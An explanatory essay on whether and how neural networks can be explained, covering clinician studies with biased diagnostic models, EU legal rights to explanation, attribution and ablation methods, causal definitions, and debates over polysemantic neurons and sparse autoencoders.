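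Correcting the network is harder than predicting it, because correction also requires medical knowledge. Doctors usually have that knowledge, so we might expect a true explanation to help them most.

### Doctors and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

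Every clinician first saw two cases without AI. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
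|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would fall well short of making up the loss.

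According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still followed the models. This may be because a highlighted region shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what the model detected there. A doctor who sees colour over a rib may assume that the model detected something in the lung behind it.

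Highlighting has done little better with accurate models. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when the software also highlighted the parts of the scan that influenced its prediction. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. All the neurosurgeons completed the three stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

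In another study in the review, 97 clinicians nonetheless rated heat maps as highly understandable and trustworthy. The study was a survey, so it did not show whether the heat maps improved diagnoses. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

One of those eight compared two kinds of highlighting with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Each of its 118 participants saw one of the three types of explanation. The counterfactual images scored significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, which fits the earlier point that people want to know why they got one answer rather than another. But the participants were not medical experts, and more trust is only desirable if the model is reliable.

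### Explanations in words

A language model can now explain a diagnosis in plain English, so readers don't have to guess what a coloured patch means. But the explanation is also model output, and even if it is fluent, it may not describe the calculation behind the diagnosis. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the system did.

Xu and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians on skin diseases, in addition to the 623 lay people. MIT IMES reports that the lay people became more accurate with help, mainly because they deferred to a system that was usually right. Wrong advice did not mislead the physicians, who did best when they saw only the prediction, without an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians listed possible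 diagnoses for various skin conditions. Because the tasks differed, the comparison does not establish that medical training protects people from bad explanations.

The physicians' resistance also depended on timing. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, they deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment, especially when it came with an explanation written by a language model. A hospital could act on this finding by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, without improving the explanations.

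*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, was more favourable to explanations. In the study, physicians diagnosed most accurately and relied on the language model's advice more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. When the model instead listed possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

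Xu's physicians did best with no explanation, and Spitzer's did best with a detailed one. The two studies differed in specialty, images and explanations, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. A plausible guess is that step-by-step reasoning helps when a doctor can check each step against the image. The steps would then serve as a list of things to look for. That list could be useful to the doctor even if it did not faithfully describe the model's calculation, but an engineer trying to repair the model would need a faithful account.

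### The Court of Justice on formulas

Courts have had to decide what counts as an explanation even though psychologists don't agree. The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

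The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as uncreditworthy. The explanation was short and readable, but it didn't fit the decision she wanted explained.

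A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

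The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

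The two kinds of explanation that the Court rejected resemble those that people demand or receive from neural networks. A full record of which neurons fired is a detailed description of every step, and a closed-form expression is a mathematical formula. The Court objected to both because they are not concise and intelligible enough, so a formula short enough for an ordinary person to follow might still be acceptable. The Court did not say how short that would be.

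The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different data about them would have led to a different result. This is close to Woodward's test for an explanation, and it can be done without mentioning neurons. The toy network's patient with an opacity, a portable scan and no fever could be told, "You would have got the answer 'no pneumonia' if we had used the fixed X-ray machine." This explanation is short and true, and the patient can challenge it by objecting that the choice of machine has nothing to do with their lungs.

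According to the Court, the purpose of the right is to let people understand the reasons for an automated decision so that they can express their point of view and contest it. An explanation fails by this standard if CK is satisfied with it but still cannot contest the refusal. This is a better standard than satisfaction, although judges usually won't have experimental evidence about what an explanation enables people to do.

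The explanation must also be accurate, since people can't effectively contest a decision if they are given a false account of it. If the Vienna court found that the score sent to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference. The Court did not require the company to give CK everything on the expert's list. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

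### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. A doctor who looks at an X-ray, considers a network's output and makes a diagnosis has arguably made the decision themselves. This may not hold if the doctor routinely follows the network. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in its own right when a lender draws strongly on it.

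The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right in Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final choice. A person can use this right if the decision has legal effects on them, or affects them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

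This covers more decisions than the GDPR right but may require less detail about how the system works. A hospital might explain a network's role by saying that the doctor weighed its output alongside a blood test and an examination. That explanation could be accurate and clear without revealing that the output depended on the scanner.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, delaying its rules on which systems count as high-risk, along with most duties for those systems. The amendment did not mention Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date is still 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations outside the amendment keep their original dates. As the Act is written, Article 86 therefore already applies.

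| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

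People may not be able to rely on Article 86 yet. It applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Read literally, these rules would let a bank keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

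Patients face a further obstacle because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, while the EU's laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests are listed in Annex I. A network that reads chest X-rays would often be high-risk only as a medical device, and its patients would then have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Under these two laws, a patient diagnosed with pneumonia can therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than a customer refused a €10 phone contract. Some systems fall under both annexes, however, and Annex III does include software that triages emergency patients.

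## When does a neuron count as a cause of the output?

An explanation that a patient can contest or an engineer can use has to pick out a few causes from many. Thousands of neurons in a large network are active for every input, and researchers have several rules for deciding how much of the output to attribute to each one. These rules can give different answers even for a network with two neurons.

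### Weights and gradients

The simplest rule multiplies a neuron's activation by its outgoing weight. For the toy patient with a fever, an opacity and a portable scan, h1 and h2 are both 1 and both have an outgoing weight of 2, so each gets 2 points of credit. Adding the constant of −1 gives the score of 3. This works because the toy network's neurons feed directly into the output. In a deep network, a neuron's outgoing weights mostly lead to other neurons, so the rule shows only what the neuron passes to them.

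Gradient times activation takes account of the later layers. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when someone nudges a value, and the software that trains networks can calculate it for every neuron at once. If F is the output and h is a neuron's activation, then

```
credit = h × ∂F/∂h
```

The toy network's score rises by 2 for each unit of h1, so the credit is again 2. The rule estimates how much of the output would disappear without the neuron by assuming that the rate measured for a small change in the neuron's activation holds until the activation reaches zero.

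A neuron's credit often depends on which other neurons fire. Suppose the toy network converted its score to a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. A score of 3 becomes a probability of 0.95, where the curve is nearly flat, so each neuron gets a credit of only 0.09. A patient with a fever and an opacity but no portable scan has a score of 1, and h1 then gets 0.39. Neuron h1 has the same activation for both patients, but h2 fires only for the first.

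Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided this problem by measuring gradients along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The credit for input i is

```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,   α from 0 to 1
```

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a rule based on the gradient at that point gives the input no credit. Integrated gradients instead takes the average gradient between a baseline of 0 and the input, which is one half, and multiplies it by the distance of 2. The resulting credit is 1, the whole change in the output. The credits from integrated gradients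 always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, a property called completeness.

Integrated gradients credit the inputs. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined a version for neurons called conductance, which is the part of the inputs' credit that flows through a given neuron h:

```
Cond_h = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂h × ∂h/∂x_i dα,   α from 0 to 1
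```

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derived an equivalent form that is easier to picture. As the input moves from the baseline to the patient, we multiply each small change in the neuron by the output's sensitivity to that neuron at that point, then add up the results. In the S-curve version of the toy network, with a baseline of three 0s, h1 and h2 now get 0.34 each, which together account for the whole rise in probability from 0.27 to 0.95.

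### Choosing a baseline

A baseline plays the same role as the comparison patient in a contrastive question, so changing the baseline changes the question. The table shows the credits for our patient's ordinary score under four baselines.

| Baseline patient | Fever | Opacity | Portable scan | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fever and portable scan, clear X-ray | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
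| Opacity only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opacity and portable scan | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The opacity's share of the credit ranges from all to none. In the last row, h2 gets no credit even though it fired, because it also fired for the baseline patient.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is near zero, and suggest a black image for networks that recognise objects. A black baseline is riskier for X-rays because a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area. Any pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image gets zero credit, however much it matters to the diagnosis.

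Two reasonable methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because the output equals that input at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Another method, which comes from economics and underlies the popular tool SHAP, switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time and averages over every possible order. It gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

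### What the scores cannot predict

People expect that increasing a feature with a positive score will increase the output, and that changing a feature with a score of zero will make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither prediction is reliable. The theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. For reasonably flexible networks, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to changes near the actual input.

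If a network's only input is a patient's temperature, completeness requires the credit for temperature to equal the output for the patient minus the output for the baseline. That difference could be the same whether the output is rising, falling or flat at the patient's actual temperature, so we can't infer from the credit whether a slightly higher temperature would raise the output.

This is a worst-case result that might not apply to real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores showed both which way to change a feature to raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau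 and colleagues recommend changing the feature, running the network again and looking at the result.

The theorem and the experiments concern scores for a network's inputs, not its neurons. But the network's later layers are a function that takes neuron activations as inputs, so scores for neurons are probably not much more reliable.

Gradients are more useful for predicting the effect of one specified change. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) removed single features (patterns of activation spread over many neurons) from four language models. When the removal had any effect, a gradient calculation correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions based on how the feature and the output varied together were right in only 17 to 35 per cent. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence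 "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing its 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation is a direct test in which we remove a neuron's contribution, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. We have to choose a replacement for the neuron's activation, usually zero, its average activation, or its activation on some other input. For the toy patient with three 1s, this choice can affect the diagnosis.

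| Change | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Set h1 to 0 | 1 | pneumonia |
| Set h2 to 0 | 1 | pneumonia |
| Set both to 0 | −1 | no pneumonia |
| Set both to their average over all eight patients (0.25) | 0 | no pneumonia |
| Set both to their average over the three patients with output "pneumonia" (0.67) | 1.67 | pneumonia |

Zero is a natural choice here because both neurons are inactive for most patients. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider setting a component to zero unprincipled unless zero is its default value. If a neuron is never near zero in normal use, setting it to zero may give the later layers an input they have never received, and that alone may change the output.

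Activation patching replaces a neuron's value with its value from a run on a matched input. In Mueller's example, a language model has to continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". We run the model on "The managers" and save one neuron's activation. Then we run it on "The manager", overwrite that neuron with the saved value and measure how far the model shifts from "is" towards "are". Because the two inputs differ only in number, any shift shows that the neuron carries information relevant to number.

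Patching can also show that a neuron is sufficient for an output. If we copy h1 = 1 from our patient into the run for a patient with none of the three findings, the score rises from −1 to 1 and the output becomes "pneumonia". Copying h2 has the same effect. So either neuron is sufficient for the diagnosis, although ablation showed that neither is necessary for our patient.

Ablation also casts doubt on the habit of explaining a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated every channel of the image network ResNet-50, one at a time. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most, or 0.2 per cent of the total, accounted for about 1.5 per cent of its effect on the network's performance. The top 10 per cent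 accounted for 31 per cent. Much of a channel's effect therefore occurs when it is only moderately active.

### Two sufficient causes

Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By this test, neither h1 nor h2 caused our patient's diagnosis, because silencing either one alone leaves the output at "pneumonia". Yet the network would have output "no pneumonia" if both had been silent, and nothing else in its hidden layer could have produced the diagnosis. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller argues that methods that change one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

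In the standard example, lightning strikes a forest at the same moment as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. The difficulty, according to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), is that the fire would have happened without the match, and also without the lightning, but it does depend on the lightning if we suppose that the arsonist dropped nothing. *What caused what?* (2017) points out that the fire is equivalent to a threshold unit with two inputs. The last step of the toy network is also exactly such a unit.

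Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned that supposition into a definition of actual cause, meaning the cause of a particular event as opposed to a general pattern. They published it in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. All three versions set three conditions:

- The cause and the effect both happened.
- With some other variables held fixed, changing the cause would have prevented the effect.
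- The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

The versions differ in the values at which we may hold other variables fixed. Under the two earlier versions, we may use values the variables did not actually have, subject to further checks that rule out spurious causes. If we set h2 to 0, the output depends on h1, so h1 was a cause. By the same reasoning, h2 was also a cause. Under the 2015 version, we may hold variables only at their actual values, so h2 must stay at 1. h1 and h2 together are then the cause, and each is only part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's measure of responsibility to the equivalent fire example and assigns each part a responsibility of one half.

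Halpern sees an advantage in the 2015 version because it distinguishes a fire that needed both lightning and a match from one that either could have started alone. The older versions call each event a cause in both cases. *What caused what?* objects that the 2015 version has the logic backwards, since it names the pair as the cause when one event would have been enough, and names each event separately when the fire needed both. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful. The 2015 version is probably more useful to an engineer who wants to reverse the diagnosis, because it identifies the pair of neurons that has to change.

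The answer also depends on how we describe the effect. If we ask why the score was 3, rather than why the output was "pneumonia", both neurons pass the simple but-for test, because removing either lowers the score. Halpern makes a similar point about the fire, which might have burned more intensely because it had two causes.

We also can't establish that a neuron caused a diagnosis by testing each link between them separately. The output for our patient depends on the score, and the score depends on h1, but the output does not depend on h1. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but the boulder did not cause his survival.

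### Networks that compensate for damage

Real language models also have backups, some of which become active only after damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking what sport Honus Wagner played. Such models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of ordinary neurons. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts at the end into a score for every possible next word.

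McGrath's team measured the importance of each layer in two ways. They calculated how much it contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred word, and they ablated it by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, ablation reduced the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one case, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more. They named this the hydra effect.

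Some later layers of ordinary neurons also helped restore the score. They normally push down the score of the preferred word, and after an ablation they pushed it down less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. An engineer who relied on ablation alone would have greatly underestimated how much those middle layers contributed to the score in the undamaged model.

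Wang and colleagues had earlier found "backup heads" (heads are the parallel units in an attention layer) in the smaller model GPT-2. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout. They don't know why a model would develop it when nobody ablates its layers in normal use.

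Both neurons fire in the toy network, whereas a backup that is silent until something breaks is closer to another of Halpern's examples, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw fails the but-for test. Her throw is still the cause under the 2015 definition, because we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The equivalent for a network is to ablate one layer while holding the later layers at the values they had in the undamaged run. McGrath's measure of direct contribution does approximately this.

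*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. They suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the inappropriate ones. If so, a neuron can fire strongly and add a lot to the running total, yet have little effect on the answer because the next layer removes most of what it added.

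### How few neurons can change an answer

Despite this redundancy, removing a small set of components can change an answer. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested an image network with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons like ResNet-50's channels. For each of 100 images, they removed filters in order of conductance until the network changed its answer. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. Removing the top ten filters according to another measure, internal influence, changed the answer for only five of the 100 images. The choice of ranking clearly matters, and working without one is hard because testing every pair of filters would take about 15 million runs for each image.

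The same study found much more redundancy in a network that classified reviews, where a relatively large number of filters influenced each answer. Hornischer and Leitgeb's edits to a language model also flipped its answers with few changes, but by pushing values far in the opposite direction rather than removing them. A large enough push can flip an answer through a neuron that contributed little to the original answer. Such a flip shows that the neuron can control the output, whereas ablation comes closer to showing what the neuron contributed.

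### Removing transistors from a game console

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried ablation on a machine that people already understood. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari console, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Some transistors were essential to only one game.

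Donkey Kong won't start without the transistors in the last group. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they are "Donkey Kong transistors", which Jonas and Kording call grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that Donkey Kong happens to need and the other games don't, and the results would be unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

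Engineers instead explain the same processor by what its parts do. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic or to a register that stores them. Each of these parts consists of smaller circuits, which in turn consist of transistors. The experiment revealed none of this structure, even though the researchers could remove any transistor and had a perfect record of every wire.

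The trouble was partly that starting a game uses many of the processor's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think ablation would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. Someone who knows that a transistor belongs to the adding circuit can explain why Donkey Kong fails without it and predict which other programs will fail.

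## Does a single neuron stand for anything a person can name?

An engineer can say what a transistor in the Atari processor does because someone designed its circuit. Researchers have no such design to consult for the neurons of a trained network. They have to infer what each neuron does, usually from the inputs that make it fire, though sometimes those inputs seem to have nothing in common.

### The cat and car neuron

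The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts that the neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others presented it as a clear example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata announced that they had misinterpreted it.

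As Barez and colleagues describe it, an easily interpreted neuron for "blue" would fire strongly at the word "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and push the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changed its activation. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. Such a neuron's firing doesn't explain much about why a network labelled a picture "cat" if the neuron would also have fired for a car.

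*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two more examples, from the image network ResNet-50. One neuron fired for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks are both dials with marks around the edge, but the birds have no obvious connection to them.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that single neurons must mean anything. We can describe the same place on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. A layer's activations are likewise a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a network could store "cat" along a direction between the axes. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some tendency to line up with neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number*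 states that this concentrates meaning in neurons to some extent but does not eliminate all polysemantic neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

For several years the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each concept had its own neuron, but it can represent more if each concept is a pattern across several neurons and the patterns overlap.

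Suppose we want to store three features of a patient (fever, opacity and portable scan) in only two neurons, A and B. These neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. If we plot A's activation on one axis and B's on the other, we can represent each feature as an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart.

```
fever         = ( 1,     0   )
opacity       = (-0.5,   0.87)
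portable scan = (-0.5,  -0.87)
```

A patient's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features they have. To detect a feature, a later neuron multiplies A and B by the two numbers in that feature's arrow and adds the results. The total is 1 if the patient has only that feature, and −0.5 (the cosine of 120 degrees) if the patient has only one of the others. The −0.5 is a false signal, but because it is negative, a ReLU in the later neuron turns it into zero.

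| Patient's findings | A | B | Read-outs (fever, opacity, scan) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fever | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Opacity | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Portable scan | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Fever and opacity | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

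The scheme works perfectly for patients with one finding. With two findings, each signal is half as strong, and a patient with all three looks the same as a patient with none. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as cats and cars. It would not work for the toy diagnosis network, which outputs "pneumonia" only when findings occur together.

Nobody could give neuron A a good label, because its activation is −0.5 for both an opacity and a portable scan. Only neuron B's activation differs between the two. Adding more features makes the confusion worse. With five arrows, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31. A ReLU removes this overlap only if the later neuron also subtracts a constant.

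### Labelling 307,200 neurons

In 2023 OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4, a stronger model, proposed a label for each neuron based on passages of text marked with the neuron's activations. It then used the label alone to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each word of other passages. The label's score depended on how closely these predictions correlated with the real activations. Only 1.7 per cent of the neurons had a label that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variation in a neuron's activations.

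A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. Automated labelling has since improved. For neurons in the later model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, automated descriptions scored 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 for human-written ones.

Dey and colleagues also found that the neurons of AlexNet, an early image network, explain it less completely than its principal components do. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, chosen in order so that each captures as much of the remaining variation in a layer's activations as possible. This gives them a built-in advantage, because no other set of the same number of directions captures more of the variation. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the network spreads information across neurons than that a single neuron has no meaning.

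Oikarinen and Weng's ablations suggest that a label can also fit the inputs that activate a channel most strongly, yet leave out most of what the channel does.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover the directions instead of labelling neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large stock. If a is the list of activations, f the list of features and a′ the reconstruction, then

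```
f  = ReLU(W·a + b)
a′ = V·f + c
training error = |a − a′|² + λ × (sum of the features)
```

The first part of the training error penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. Training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c, and each column of V is one feature's arrow. Given A and B for thousands of patients who mostly have one finding each, a good sparse autoencoder should recover the three arrows in the example.

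In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a small model with 512 neurons and found features that seemed to have clear meanings, including one for God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the excitement faded over the next two years. Different teams got different features from the same model. A feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. When researchers used the features for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well.

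Sparse autoencoders have produced features that look interpretable even when trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. This may be because the text itself contains overlapping features and a random network largely preserves them. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but you often can't tell which ones from the usual overall scores. So even if a label accurately predicts when a feature is active, the network may not have learned the feature or may not use it.

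Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Sparsity was one of the main reasons to use sparse autoencoders, because an explanation with fewer units is easier to follow. If neurons are just as sparse, there is less reason to train an autoencoder, which may introduce errors of its own.

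### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He argues mainly that a network's own neurons are its understandable parts, and that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He begins with neuron 4e:55, whose grid of cats and cars he had seen hundreds of times without asking what one thing the pictures might share. When he did ask, he quickly saw that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. He reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or shape common to cars, dogs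 and other objects.

The flames and the pool table are better evidence than the cats and cars, because the V-shape reading predicts them and "cats and cars" does not. Without such predictions, a clever person can find something in common among almost any set of examples. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then reveals that they are all made in Italy. The example shows how a real pattern might escape notice, but also how easy it is to make one up. Anyone who proposes such a label should test it on new examples, including some that fit the label but look nothing like the originals.

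The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed especially hard to understand, because researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If superposition came simply from having too few neurons, those changes should not have helped so much.

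For the mixtures that remain, he proposes an explanation he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and each addition can lead to others. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The things grouped this way are related, at least in how the network processes them, whereas superposition groups unrelated things because they rarely occur together.

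Some neurons that seemed to respond to a mixture of things turned out to have a common pattern when he looked more closely. In one large model, a neuron fired mostly for "pr" but also for encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. He concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has found a good explanation of it yet.

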